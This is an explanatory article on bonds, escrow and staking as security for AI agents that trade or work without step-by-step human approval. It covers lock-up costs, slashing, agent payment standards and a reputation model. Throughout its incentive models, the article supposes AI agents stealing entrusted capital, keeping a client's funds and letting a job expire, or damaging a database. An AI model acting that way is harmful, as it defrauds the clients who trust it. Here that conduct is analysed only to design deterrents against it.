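# The cost of locking up collateral, and whether liquid staking weakens the bonds that AI agents post

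## Bonds, staking and tokens issued against stake

A bond is money or tokens that someone posts as security for a promise, some or all of which they lose if they break an agreed rule. Builders post bonds to guarantee that they will finish a job, and defendants post bail to guarantee that they will turn up in court. AI agents can post bonds too. An AI agent here means software, usually built around a language model, that buys data, trades or runs code without a person approving each step. Such an agent may have no legal name and no assets within a court's reach, so its bond may be one of the few things a stranger can take from it.

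Reputation is the usual alternative to a bond, but a bond works even on an agent that does not mind losing its reputation. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that wins more business as its record improves but can also cheat once and start again under a new identity. When new identities are easy to get, the threat of a bad reputation is a much weaker deterrent. A good reputation can even make cheating more tempting, because clients entrust more money to the agent that has it.

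### The life of a bond

AgentChain, a market for AI computing, follows the usual sequence, which one of its developers described in the *ERC-8004* thread on Ethereum Magicians, a forum for people who write standards for the Ethereum blockchain. The client first pays a fee into escrow, where it stays until the job is over. A worker claims the task, locks up its own collateral, and returns a result with a cryptographic fingerprint of the computation. Anyone can then dispute the result during a challenge window.

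Usually nobody objects, and the worker recovers its bond and collects the fee. If someone does object, the two sides split the computation into pieces, find the piece they disagree on, and split that piece again, repeating until a single step remains. Eleven rounds are enough for a computation of four billion steps. A proof of that one step decides who is right, and the winner collects both bonds. A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain, can hold all of this money and release it by fixed rules.

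An agent's bond stays locked until the challenge window closes, even if the work took only a minute, because a bond returned before anyone could check the work would secure nothing. A longer window gives watchers more time to catch a bad result, but it keeps the agent's money idle for longer.

Bonds are often used alongside escrow, which holds the client's money so that a worker that cheats goes unpaid. A bond serves a different purpose: it holds the worker's own money, so a worker caught cheating can end up poorer than if it had never taken the job.

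### Proof of stake and the tokens built on it

Most of the experience with bonds of this kind comes from proof of stake, the method Ethereum and many other blockchains use to keep their records accurate. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together with nobody in charge. Under proof of stake, the computers that propose and check new entries, called validators, must first lock up some of the chain's own currency as their stake. The minimum on Ethereum is 32 ether (ETH), according to *SoK*, a survey of staking by Gogol, Velner and colleagues (2024). Validators earn rewards for their work. A validator that provably breaks the rules, for example by signing two conflicting blocks, automatically loses some or all of its stake, which is called slashing. Some writers, including Gogol and colleagues, also use the word for the penalties on validators that merely miss a duty. A validator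 that wants to leave must pass through an exit queue and then a withdrawal delay. In 2024 the queue alone took at least 32 minutes. Like a challenge window, the wait allows time for evidence of misconduct to emerge while the stake can still be slashed.

a16z crypto's *The cryptoeconomics of slashing* uses an example about bribery to explain why protocols should slash individual validators, even though a successful attack would ruin the value of the currency they hold. Suppose that *N* validators each hold a stake worth *S*, and that an attack needs a third of them. Without slashing, a successful attack wipes out everyone's stake, including that of validators who refused to join. A briber can therefore offer slightly more than the normal reward if the attack fails, and any positive sum if it succeeds. Accepting is better in both cases, and the attack costs the briber almost nothing. With slashing,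 a validator that refuses keeps *S* and one that accepts loses it, so the briber must pay at least *S* to each validator it bribes, or (*N*/3) × *S* in total.

The validators had just as much to lose in the first case, but they could not avoid the loss by behaving well, so it gave them no reason to do so. Likewise, any bond deters an agent from cheating only through the losses the agent would avoid by not cheating.

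Locked stake is useless for anything else, and three inventions give some of its use back:

- A liquid staking token (LST) is a tradable claim on staked tokens and their rewards. Lido's stETH is the best known. The holder can sell it or borrow against it while the underlying ether stays staked.
- Restaking means pledging tokens that are already staked as security for further services, each with its own slashing rules. EigenLayer introduced it on Ethereum.
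- A liquid restaking token is a tradable claim on restaked tokens.

By the end of 2023, liquid staking tokens (LSTs) accounted for 37% of all staked ether. Gogol and colleagues put deposits at $58 billion in liquid staking, $25 billion in restaking and $15 billion in liquid restaking.

### Where AI agents meet bonds and escrow today

AI agents have nothing on that scale yet. They have a way to pay, a way to build a public record and a draft standard for escrow. None of the three includes a bond, but one could be added to each.

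The payment method is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. A program requests something from a web server, the server replies with a price, and the program repeats its request with a signed payment attached. An intermediary checks the payment and settles it on a blockchain, nearly always in the dollar-pegged token USDC. Coinbase has handed the protocol over to the x402 Foundation, which the Linux Foundation launched in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard and Google (Linux Foundation, 2026). *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a Chainalysis analysis of x402 payments on Base, the blockchain that Coinbase started. Agents and other programs had made more than 138 million of these payments by the third quarter of 2026, and over 87% were for less than ten cents.

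It is very unclear how much of this comes from AI agents. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) traced $52.7 million in x402 settlements across three blockchains and excluded about half as self-payment, bulk transfers or sales by merchants with hardly any buyers. Of the remaining $25.6 million, between 0.6% and 7.5% looked like payments by agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over sixteen months. Hodge's tests may miss agents that repeatedly buy the same thing at the same price, but the market would still be small even if the true figure were several times higher.

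An x402 payment does not oblige the seller to deliver. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of payments between agents, lists this separation of payment from service among the open problems. A buyer can accept the loss of ten cents and go to another seller, but before a large purchase it would want some assurance about the seller.

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an Ethereum application standard proposed in August 2025, is meant to supply that assurance. It sets out three public registries: one for agents' identities, one for feedback from their clients, and one for independent checks of their work. The standard contains no bond and leaves incentives and slashing to whichever protocol does the checking. A participant in the *ERC-8004* thread defended the omission, arguing that a bond without a way to settle disputes gives too little security for most uses, and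 that agents' jobs vary too much for one design to fit them all. The first argument is surely right, since AgentChain's bond would be worth little without its procedure for finding the disputed step.

The identity and feedback registries have run on Ethereum since January 2026. The registry for independent checks, which staked validators would carry out, has not launched there. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) reported in September that the designers had withdrawn this registry for rework and that the whole standard was still a draft. That leaves only feedback for judging agents, and its quality is poor. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains up to May 2026. Only 3% to 15%, depending on the chain, had a valid registration file with a working service behind it. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers showed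 signs of being sock puppets, and the median cost of faking or wrecking a reputation was under six cents. Singh also points out that an agent's identity is a token its owner can sell, and that the buyer acquires the agent's good record with it.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, February 2026) defines an escrow process for jobs. The client funds the job, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator named at the outset either releases the payment to the agent or returns it to the client. If the deadline passes first, the client gets a refund. The evaluator's decision cannot be appealed. The standard was still a draft in late November 2026, though a participant in its forum thread, *ERC-8183*, has welcomed a first production deployment.

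The agent doing the work posts no bond in the core design, which can matter when the client entrusts it with capital. In one of the specification's examples, a client hires an agent to convert one token into another and hands over the capital at the start. The agent must deposit the converted tokens before it can submit the job. Suppose the fee is $20 and the capital is $10,000. An agent that keeps the capital and lets the job expire gives up only the $20 fee, which goes back to the client. None of the recovery steps in the example returns the $10,000.

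Crapis and colleagues suggest reputation or staking for high-value jobs to guard against dishonest evaluators. An implementer in the *ERC-8183* thread has described a slashable stake for evaluators and says that with any such bond, an evaluator must stand to lose more than it could gain from corruption.

### Why an agent would mind losing money, or leaving it idle

A bond can only work on an agent whose choices respond to money, but the agent does not need to enjoy wealth or feel a loss. An agent with an open-ended goal, such as growing a fund or searching for new materials, can nearly always get further with more money, because money buys computing power, data and help. AI researchers call money an instrumental goal because it is useful for pursuing almost any other goal.

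Agents' current spending fits the argument. The developers in Grigera Naón's report give agents budgets for computing power, live web data and tools for checking code. In late 2025, the median new wallet made a payment only 73 days after receiving its first deposit. By the third quarter of 2026, that gap had shrunk to 18 minutes.

A bond can therefore cost such an agent something in two ways. The agent may forfeit the money, and it loses the use of that money while the bond is locked up, even if the full amount is returned.

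The argument has limits. Wallet records do not show what an agent is trying to achieve, and most of today's agents carry out tasks that people set, with money that people supply. About 90% of the active wallets that Chainalysis could assess received another deposit within 30 days. If a developer refills the wallet after a forfeiture, the developer has borne the loss and the agent may carry on as before. An agent with a single narrow task and a budget it cannot keep may not care about leftover money. In such cases the bond gives the owner a reason to prevent misconduct, and the owner then has to control the agent.

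### Lock-up cost and retained exposure

Whether a bond is worth having depends on its lock-up cost and the agent's retained exposure. The lock-up cost is what the agent could have earned on the posted money, less what the money earns while posted. Retained exposure is what the agent itself would lose if the bond were forfeited, after accounting for all sales, loans, hedges and guarantees. Honest and dishonest agents both pay the lock-up cost for as long as their money is tied up, but only retained exposure deters dishonesty.

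An agent that posts a $10,000 bond for a month, and could have earned $200 with the money elsewhere, has a lock-up cost of $200 and a retained exposure of $10,000. If the contract holding the bond pays $150 in interest, the lock-up cost drops to $50 and the agent still stands to lose the full $10,000. If the agent instead sells its claim on the bond for $10,000 in cash, the lock-up cost disappears because the agent has its money back, but the retained exposure disappears too. A client who checks the contract will still find $10,000 there, but if the agent cheats, the buyer of the claim will bear the loss.

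Paying interest on locked collateral lowers the lock-up cost without reducing retained exposure, whereas an outright sale reduces both. Liquid staking, borrowing against stake, restaking and guarantees fall between the two, at a point that depends on their terms.

The model by Gatta and colleagues gives a first idea of what is at stake for the designer. Let the agent be able to steal a share θ of the value that clients entrust to it, and let it earn a fee *f* on that value if it stays honest. It posts a bond equal to a share *k* of the same value, and locking up a dollar costs it *a*. Leave aside its reputation, the effort of doing good work and the cost of setting up a new identity. Within a single period, cheating then pays better than honesty whenever

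θ − *f* − *k*(1 − *a*) > 0.

The bond therefore has to exceed (θ − *f*)/(1 − *a*). With θ at 50%, *f* at 5% and no lock-up cost, the minimum is 45% of the entrusted value. A lock-up cost of four cents on the dollar raises it to about 47%, because a larger bond increases both the loss the agent risks by cheating and the running cost of staying honest.

The second effect depends on the model's assumption that only the honest agent bears the lock-up cost, because the cheat takes the money and forfeits its stake in the same period. If a cheat's bond is locked for as long as an honest agent's, the cost cancels out and the required bond returns to 45%. So the lock-up cost either has no effect on deterrence or weakens it, and in both cases the honest agent pays it out of its fee.

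Gatta and colleagues mention two ways to reduce the cost of locking up a bond, but do not analyze them. The designer could reinvest the stake and pay the agent a return, or require the bond in illiquid tokens, which cost little to lock up because the agent could not have done much else with them. However, an agent with no other use for a token may not greatly mind losing it, in which case the bond would hardly deter misbehavior.

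## What it costs an agent to leave money locked up

If an agent earns *r* a year on free capital and posts a bond of *B* dollars that earns *y* a year, the lock-up cost over *T* years is about

*B*(*r* − *y*)*T*.

This formula, and the one for a delayed refund further down, are this reference's own arithmetic.

Suppose an agent earns an illustrative 40% a year on its capital and posts a $4,000 bond for 13 weeks, or a quarter of a year. If the bond sits idle, the lock-up costs $4,000 × 0.40 × 0.25 = $400. If the bond earns 3% a year, the cost falls to $370. These figures use simple interest, which treats 40% a year as 10% a quarter. If the agent reaches 40% only by reinvesting its gains throughout the year, it earns about 8.8% a quarter, and the idle bond costs $351. A designer should therefore check whether an agent's annual return includes compounding.

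The interest is worth $30 whatever the agent earns elsewhere, so it matters a great deal to an agent with poor alternatives and hardly at all to one with good ones:

| Return on free capital | Cost of an idle bond | Cost if the bond earns 3% | Share of the cost removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 | $20 | 60% |
| 40% | $400 | $370 | 7.5% |
| 100% | $1,000 | $970 | 3% |

An agent with high returns gains much more from being able to use its principal again. If the 40% agent could borrow $3,000 against its bond, it would earn $300 with the money over the 13 weeks, before interest on the loan. *Why Stake When You Can Borrow?* (Chitra and Evans, 2020) discusses loans of this kind for validators. In the paper's example, a validator with 1,000 staked tokens receives 750 new tokens that it can use elsewhere, and must return them to recover its stake.

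### Bonds that pay interest

Economists studied the same problem in employment long before token staking existed. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying officials a wage high enough to deter bribery and charging them an entrance fee to recover the cost. The fee works as a bond because an official who loses the job loses the high wages that the fee paid for. Ritter and Taylor (1997), in *Economic Models of Employee Motivation*, describe the general version, in which the worker gives the firm some money at the start and the firm repays it with interest if the worker performs adequately.

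If that interest matches what the worker could have earned elsewhere, *r* equals *y* and the lock-up cost is zero, though the worker can still lose the whole bond. This works well for someone whose alternative is a savings account, but no bond contract can safely match the return of an agent that earns 40% elsewhere.

Even so, Ritter and Taylor report that jobs with an explicit bond are extremely rare. Akerlof and Katz (1986), in *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?*, discuss two likely reasons. Workers may be unable to borrow the money for a bond, and a dishonest firm could dismiss a good worker to keep the bond. The first reason probably applies even more strongly to AI agents, since few lenders would give an unsecured loan to software with no legal name. A smart contract can reduce the second problem, but only if whoever judges the agent's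 work is honest.

Akerlof and Katz also examine a substitute that needs no money up front. The firm holds back part of the worker's early pay in what amounts to a trust fund. The fund earns interest, and the worker forfeits it if the firm catches them shirking. But the fund starts out empty. If shirking is worth *v* a week to the worker and the firm has a chance *p* of noticing it each week, the fund deters shirking only once it exceeds *v*/*p*. With a gain of $100 a week and a 5% chance of detection, the fund must exceed $2,000.

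An agent could build up a bond from withheld fees in the same way. It would avoid posting capital at the start, but its first clients would have little protection. Akerlof and Katz conclude that a firm should monitor new workers closely and monitor them less as the fund grows, which seems sensible for agents too.

### Why a late refund is a weaker threat

High returns also reduce how much an agent minds losing its bond. The agent gets the money back only after *T* years, when the bond will have grown to *B*(1 + *y*)^*T*. An agent that earns *r* could reach the same sum by investing a smaller amount today, so the refund is now worth only

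*B*((1 + *y*)/(1 + *r*))^*T*.

An agent that earns 40% a year on its money values a $4,000 refund due in a year at $4,000/1.4 = $2,857 if the bond pays no interest. If the bond pays 3%, the value rises to $2,943. An agent that earns 5% a year values the refund from the bond without interest at $3,810.

Suppose the 40% agent can steal $3,000 from a client today, but would lose a $4,000 bond that it would otherwise recover in a year. $3,000 invested at 40% grows to $4,200 in a year, which is more than the refund. The agent therefore does better by stealing unless it would earn at least $143 today by doing the job honestly. Seizing the bond sooner would not help, because the agent could not have spent that money before the refund date.

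This loss of deterrence comes from the delay between the theft and the refund, so it remains even when cheats and honest agents pay the same lock-up cost. That shared cost cancels out in the single-period model by Gatta and colleagues.

The threat of losing the bond depends on how long the agent would still have to wait for its refund at the moment it could cheat, so the threat gets stronger as the release date approaches. At the start of a one-year lock, the $4,000 refund is worth $2,857 to the 40% agent, and after nine months it is worth $3,677. A bond on a job with a long challenge window is therefore weakest while the agent is doing the work, which is usually when it has the chance to cheat.

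The designer has to weigh this against the extra cheating that a longer window catches. Suppose watchers catch 80% of bad results within one week and 90% within 13 weeks. For the 40% agent, the expected loss from cheating is about $3,180 with the short window and $3,310 with the long one. The extra 12 weeks add $130 to the deterrent but about $370 to the honest agent's lock-up cost. The longer window is not worthwhile in this case, but it would be if watchers caught only 30% of bad results in the first week.

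### Estimating the return, the yield and the length of the lock

*r* should be the return the agent would have earned on the money it locks up, which may be far below its average return. A trading agent might earn 40% on its first $20,000 and only a savings rate on the rest. If it can post a $4,000 bond from the rest, the lock-up costs it only the savings rate on that $4,000. If the agent can borrow at 12%, *r* is at most 12%, because it can replace the locked money with a loan. If a developer supplies the bond, *r* is the return the developer would have earned on that money. A risky return should also count for less than a safe one of the same size.

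Competition will probably keep many agents' returns down. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an August 2026 essay on whether software with no accountable owner should have to hold capital, soniafpearson observes that an advantage is worthless if every agent has it. Competing agents would lower the price of their own work and bid up the price of computing power. This is a reason to doubt that a 40% return would last, but an agent with a scarce skill or a short-lived opportunity could still earn far more than that on a small sum.

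A designer who cannot see an agent's accounts can estimate *r* from the fees the agent charges. If an agent charges $100 more for the same job when the bond rises by $1,000 for 13 weeks, then *r* − *y* is about 100/(1,000 × 0.25), or 40%. This estimate is probably too high, because part of the $100 pays for the risk that an honest agent will lose its bond by mistake.

The yield *y* is easier to find. Dollar tokens in an escrow contract normally earn nothing. Staked ether paid around 3.6% a year in March 2024, according to *Leverage Staking with Liquid Staking Derivatives (LSDs)* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024). High advertised yields can overstate the real return, because many blockchains pay them by creating new tokens, which dilutes existing ones. *Towards an Optimal Staking Design* (Oderbolz, Marosvölgyi and Hafner, 2024) lists an average reward of 18.9% for the blockchain Cosmos and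 4.5% for Ethereum. Inflation was 14% on Cosmos and 0.1% on Ethereum, so the gap after inflation was only about half a percentage point. The designer should also measure *r* and *y* in the same currency, because an agent that counts its earnings in dollars but posts ether risks a fall in the price of ether.

*T* is the time from when the agent loses the use of the money until it can spend it again. That includes the job, the challenge window, any dispute, and the exit queue and withdrawal delay if the bond consists of staked tokens. A published minimum staking period may cover only part of this. Oderbolz and colleagues give a minimum of 28 days for the blockchain Polkadot and zero for Ethereum, yet an Ethereum validator still has to wait in the exit queue.

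A bond often costs an agent much more during the waiting periods than during the job itself. A one-day job with a seven-day challenge window, backed by tokens that take 28 days to unstake, ties up the bond for 36 days. That costs the 40% agent about $158 on $4,000 before any yield, and the day of work accounts for just over $4 of it. If one job in 20 leads to a dispute that lasts another 60 days, the average lock grows by three days. An agent that keeps the same bond posted for a series of jobs can spread the unstaking delay over all of them.

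Designers cannot simply cut *T* to make bonds cheaper. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) gives a mathematical justification for long waits before unstaking. It shows that proof of stake with slashing can make attacks expensive if the attacker controls less than two-thirds of the stake and messages between validators arrive within a known time.

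### Do lock-up costs change what people do?

In *More (or Less) Economic Limits of the Blockchain*, Gans and Gandal (2019) treat illiquidity as the only cost of proof of stake. In their model, a validator's cost per period is the interest rate times the value of its stake. Validators join until their combined cost equals the total rewards, so the total stake equals the rewards divided by the interest rate. If a protocol pays $1 million a year and stakers could earn 5% elsewhere, they will stake $20 million. At 10%, they will stake $10 million. Raising the minimum stake per validator reduces the number of validators but doesn't change the total stake.

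Gans and Gandal conclude that proof of stake is as expensive as Bitcoin's proof of work, with the cost of idle money replacing the cost of electricity. Their argument about security applies less well to bonds. The attacker in their model pays the cost of locking up a majority stake during the attack but never forfeits the stake, whereas forfeiture is the main point of a bond.

Chitra (2020), in *Competitive equilibria between staking and on-chain lending*, models what happens when holders can earn more by lending their tokens on the same blockchain than by staking them. Each holder divides its tokens between staking and a lending pool according to the returns and its own tolerance for risk. The lending rate follows a formula from Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, in which the interest rate for borrowers rises to 50% a year when the whole pool has been borrowed. As holders move tokens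 into the pool, the rate falls and staking becomes attractive again, so the amount staked can swing widely.

For one version of the model, Chitra proved a sharp transition between a state in which holders mostly stake and one in which they mostly lend. In simulations with 512 holders, lending prevailed over staking on average whenever the token's monetary policy was deflationary, whatever the settings of the lending formula. The network's security falls without anyone intending harm, because holders move their tokens to wherever returns are higher.

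The model lets holders unstake immediately, so the swings are faster than they would be on a chain with a waiting period. Real stakers also seem to care about more than the highest yield. Galaxy, a cryptocurrency investment firm, reports that many users have historically preferred staking to lending, and attributes this to steadier returns and less immediate risk. Liquid staking tokens now let holders do both. Paying more doesn't always attract more stake. *Equilibrium Staking Levels in a Proof-of-Stake Blockchain* (John, Rivera and Saleh, 2021) shows that higher rewards dilute the tokens of short-term investors, who may then buy fewer of them. Under some conditions, this also reduces how much long-term investors stake.

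The measured effects are in the direction Chitra predicted, but they are small. *Equilibrium staking rewards* (Aliyev, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) finds that a 1% increase in the US federal funds rate goes with a 0.089% drop in the staking ratio, the share of a blockchain's tokens that holders have staked. A 1% increase in the yields available on other blockchains goes with a later drop of 0.096%. A designer cannot use these figures to predict how an agent that could earn 40% elsewhere would behave, because that extra return is many times larger than any plausible rise in the federal funds rate.

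Oderbolz and colleagues studied lock-ups using weekly data on six blockchains from 2022 and 2023. Longer minimum staking periods and slashable collateral were both associated with weaker growth in the staking ratio. In their model of the ratio's weekly change, the coefficients were −0.073 for each extra day of minimum staking and −0.245 for slashable collateral. Both were significant only at the 10% level, and the full model explained about 5% of the variation. The slashing measure records only whether a chain can slash collateral, so it doesn't distinguish mild penalties from harsh ones. With only six chains, any other difference between them could explain the result, and they call it preliminary.

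Until the Shapella upgrade in April 2023, Ethereum validators could not withdraw their stake, yet many people staked anyway. Oderbolz and colleagues note that demand rose once withdrawals became possible. People will evidently accept a long and uncertain lock-up if they expect to hold the asset regardless, as many owners of ether do. An agent that needs its money for computing power next week would find such a lock-up much harder to accept.

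Such an agent can also take its business to a client that asks for no bond. In an essay, soniafpearson compares capital requirements to a tax and warns that very high ones push activity elsewhere, as an 80% requirement on banks would push lending to less regulated firms. With bonds, the agents with the best uses for their money would tend to leave first, since they give up the most income for the same lock-up. A client that sets its bond too high may therefore drive away capable agents and keep those that had little other use for the capital.

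## Choosing a collateral ratio the honest agent can afford

A bond that is too small doesn't deter cheating, because every agent can afford it, including those that plan to cheat. The bond must therefore be large enough to deter cheating but small enough that honest agents still take part, and sometimes no bond meets both conditions.

Let *G* be what the agent gains by cheating, *p* the chance that someone detects it, and *s* the share of the bond that a caught agent forfeits. Suppose that the agent collects its fee either way and keeps whatever it took. Cheating then costs it *psB* on average, so the bond deters only if

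*B* ≥ *G*/(*ps*).

An honest agent will accept the job only if its margin *m*, the fee minus the cost of doing the work, covers the lock-up cost:

*m* ≥ *B*(*r* − *y*)*T*.

Suppose an agent could steal $2,000, watchers would catch it half the time, and a caught agent loses its whole bond. To deter theft, the bond must be at least $4,000, which is a collateral ratio of 40% if the client entrusts the agent with $10,000. If the agent's capital costs 40% a year, an idle $4,000 bond costs it $1,600 a year, so a margin of $150 covers a lock of about 4.9 weeks.

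If the job, the challenge window and any dispute take three weeks in total, the agent can afford a bond of up to $6,500, so the client can set it anywhere from $4,000 to $6,500. If they take six weeks, the agent can afford only $3,250, which is too little to deter cheating.

Accounting for the delay before the refund raises the minimum bond by about 3%, to roughly $4,120, for a lock of just under five weeks. It also shortens the longest affordable lock to 4.7 weeks.

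### Widening the range

Faster disputes help by reducing *T*. Other changes let the agent afford a longer lock:

| Change to the example | Smallest bond that deters | Longest lock the margin covers |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4,000 | 4.9 weeks |
| The bond earns 3% a year | $4,000 | 5.3 weeks |
| The chance of detection rises to 80% | $2,500 | 7.8 weeks |
| The agent's margin doubles to $300 | $4,000 | 9.8 weeks |
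| A caught agent must also return the $2,000 | $2,000 | 9.8 weeks |

Even a large bond can be affordable if it is locked only briefly. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a proposal for governing markets of AI agents through smart contracts, ties the minimum stake to the chance of detection and requires the reward for a task to cover the cost of the lock-up. In one of its cases, locking a stake of $376,259 for 24 hours costs about $52 at 5% a year. It would cost the 40% agent about $412.

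The last row of the table follows a condition from *ECO/CPO-DAG* (Cochinescu, 2026), a design for penalizing supply-chain companies whose signed records contradict each other. If the agent also loses its gain when it is caught, it profits only when it escapes detection, and the minimum bond falls to *G*(1 − *p*)/(*ps*). This lower minimum applies only if the client can recover the money, for example because the contract delays the agent's withdrawals. Once the agent has moved the money to another wallet, the higher minimum applies again.

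Cochinescu also models how extra watchers improve detection. If each of *h* independent watchers has a chance *q* of noticing a contradiction, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*h*. With *q* at 20%, three watchers give 49% and seven give 79%. In the version of the model that includes time, twice as many watchers reach the same chance of detection in half the time, so the designer could halve the challenge window without weakening the deterrent. Watchers that run the same software may all miss the same contradictions, in which case adding more would help much less. In Cochinescu's system, a company whose lies never contradict each other escapes detection, so no bond can deter it.

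Detection also has to distinguish cheats from honest agents. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) calculates stakes for people who supply soil-carbon readings, using a test that wrongly flags honest readings 5% of the time. The test catches the smallest manipulation considered only 7.7% of the time, so deterring it takes a stake 36.8 times the gain from cheating. It catches the largest manipulation 29.4% of the time, and the required stake falls to 4.1 times the gain.

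The higher figures fit *G*/(*p* − *e*), where *G* is the gain from cheating, *p* is the chance of detection and *e* is the false-alarm rate. The formula subtracts *e* because honest suppliers sometimes lose their stakes too, so only the extra risk from cheating deters it. Dividing the gain by *p* alone would give only 13 and 3.4 times the gain. With a stake of 36.8 times the gain, an honest supplier would lose 1.8 times the gain to false alarms on average, and hardly any client would pay enough to cover that.

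Even rare mistaken forfeitures make bonding more expensive for an honest agent. If 2% of honest jobs in the $4,000 example ended in one, the minimum bond would rise to $4,167 and the agent would lose an average of $83 per job to errors. The remaining $67 of its margin would cover the cost of locking up the bond for about two weeks.

### When the agent also has a reputation to lose

An agent that expects repeat business also loses future fees when it cheats. Gatta and colleagues include this loss in their full model by giving the agent a reputation score and a track record, which together determine *v*, the value that clients entrust to it.

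As in the single-period version, θ is the stealable share, *f* and *k* are the fee and the bond per dollar of *v*, and *a* is the cost of locking up a dollar. An honest agent now also spends on quality, which improves its future score. A cheat pays *c* to set up again and restarts with a poor reputation. The model assumes that every cheat loses its whole bond, so *p* and *s* are both 1.

The temptation function Δ is the total value of cheating now minus the total value of staying honest:

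Δ = (θ − *f* − *k* + *ak*)*v* − *c* + β*V*(restart) − [β*V*(next) − *cost of quality*].

Here β is the weight the agent puts on the next period, and *V* is the value of all its future business from a given reputation. The agent picks the quality that maximizes the bracket, and it cheats if Δ is positive. The first two terms compare the payoffs within one period, and the rest measures what the agent's reputation is worth.

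A larger bond makes both choices less valuable. The paper's numerical section uses settings of θ = 70%, *f* = 6%, *a* = 3% and β = 0.9 in one of its cases. Suppose an agent with a perfect reputation handles $10,000 per period, and reputations change so slowly that it can count on that volume for as long as it stays honest. The paper's formulas then give:

| | No bond | 10% bond |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying honest | $6,000 | $5,700 |
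| Value of cheating and starting again | $6,554 | $5,551 |

The 10% bond costs the honest agent $30 per period, which reduces the value of honesty by $300. It reduces the value of cheating by about $1,000, enough to change the agent's choice.

A bond of about 8% would be just enough in this case, while the single-period rule, which ignores future business, would require 61%. The gap is large because the agent's future fees are worth almost as much as what it could steal. If β were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the minimum would be about 56%. A designer who does not know how patient an agent is, or how long its market will last, should therefore choose a bond closer to the single-period figure.

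The bond also changes which agents are most tempted. When reputations change slowly, temptation rises with reputation if

(θ − *k*)(1 − β) − *f* + *ak* > 0,

and falls if the left side is negative. With the settings above, the switch happens at a bond of about 14%. Below that, more reputable agents are more tempted. Above it, they have more to lose by cheating than they could steal.

More collateral does not always reduce the temptation to cheat. A cheat loses an extra dollar of bond once, while an honest agent pays *a* every period to keep it locked up, or *a*/(1 − β) in total. With β at 0.95, that total is $0.50 if *a* is 2.5%, but $1.50 if *a* is 7.5%. In the second case, a larger bond makes cheating more attractive relative to honesty for agents with a lot of business.

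Gatta and colleagues show that this does not create new cheats when reputations change very slowly, because the agents it affects still prefer to stay honest. Their proof requires the fee *f* to exceed the lock-up cost *ak*. They leave the opposite case, which they call over-staking, for future work. A designer who respects the participation limit should avoid over-staking anyway, because an agent with a free choice would not take such jobs.

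The perverse effect is probably less common than the model suggests. If an agent discounts the future at the same rate it could earn on its money, and forgone earnings are the only cost of the bond, then *a* cannot exceed 1 − β. The two are equal when the bond pays no interest and the agent never expects to withdraw it. Such a bond is worth nothing to the agent, so the threat of losing it has no effect. *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks* (Alston, Bugge and Lehr, 2025) similarly compares very long staking terms to an entry fee that the validator has already spent. Paying interest on the bond, or letting the agent withdraw it between jobs, would give the agent something to lose.

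Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically, for lock-up costs from 1% to 7.5% per period and values of β from 0.925 to 0.975. The range of reputations at which cheating is profitable generally shrank as the bond grew, and was generally smaller when a cheating agent had to start again under a new identity than when it could keep its old one. The formulas for slow-moving reputations matched the full solution closely when the score and track record moved 0.1% of the way to their new values each period, but became less accurate as that figure rose to 20%.

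An unnecessarily large bond can also reduce the quality of honest work. The lock-up cost makes extra business less profitable, so the agent has less reason to invest in the reputation that attracts that business. Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger bond never increases the effort of an agent that always stays honest, and may reduce it. They recommend the smallest collateral ratio that still deters cheating.

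### One bond for many jobs

A busy agent may want to start new jobs while earlier ones are still open to challenge. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a protocol called Recourse that allows this. Recourse compensates clients when an agent with permission to act damages something repairable, such as a database. Before each action, a contract sets what the agent may touch, how to repair any damage, and how to calculate a payout up to a cap.

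Recourse admits a new action only if the locked bond covers that action's maximum payout plus everything the agent might still owe on earlier actions. With a $10,000 bond and a payout cap of $1,000 per action, an agent can have ten actions open at once. A slow dispute over one of them ties up $1,000 of the bond, and the agent can keep working with the rest.

The required bond then depends on how quickly actions close. An agent that starts five actions a week, each open for two weeks, needs $10,000. If each closes within a week, it needs $5,000.

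Bindschaedler and colleagues tested Recourse on a simulated database with deliberately injected faults. Uncompensated harm was 49.8% lower (95% confidence interval ±12.6 percentage points) than under a system that checked permissions and repaired what it could but paid no compensation. Ordinary centralized escrow with the same payout rule achieved exactly the same reduction. The blockchain's advantage is that the agent's operator cannot refuse to pay or block a challenge.

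Payouts explain only part of the improvement. In one comparison, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. Bond payouts covered 1,198 units of that drop. The other 1,332 units of harm never happened, because the systems' admission policies let different sets of actions run.

In the tests, a bond of half the payout cap left 6,260 units of harm uncompensated, and a bond equal to the cap left 4,760. Larger bonds brought no further reduction, while the share of the bond in use fell from 67% to 3%. Extra collateral did help when many actions failed together, and a bond of ten times the cap covered bursts of eight failures but not sixteen. An agent that runs one action at a time therefore has little reason to post the ten times the cap that the sample contracts require.

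A bond large enough to compensate clients may still be too small to deter cheating. If an agent gains $2,000 by cheating and Recourse orders a payout of $1,000, the agent still profits, even with $10,000 in the vault. To deter cheating, the contract would have to add a penalty to the payout, and the total would have to exceed *G*/*p*.

Recourse also depends on people willing to challenge false claims. When nobody challenged them in the simulation, losses rose to about five times their normal level. A challenger must also post a bond. If that bond matches the claimant's and checking the claim costs almost nothing, a challenge is worthwhile only if it is more likely than not to succeed. Checking a small claim can easily cost more than the challenger stands to win.

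### How much of a stake blockchains actually take

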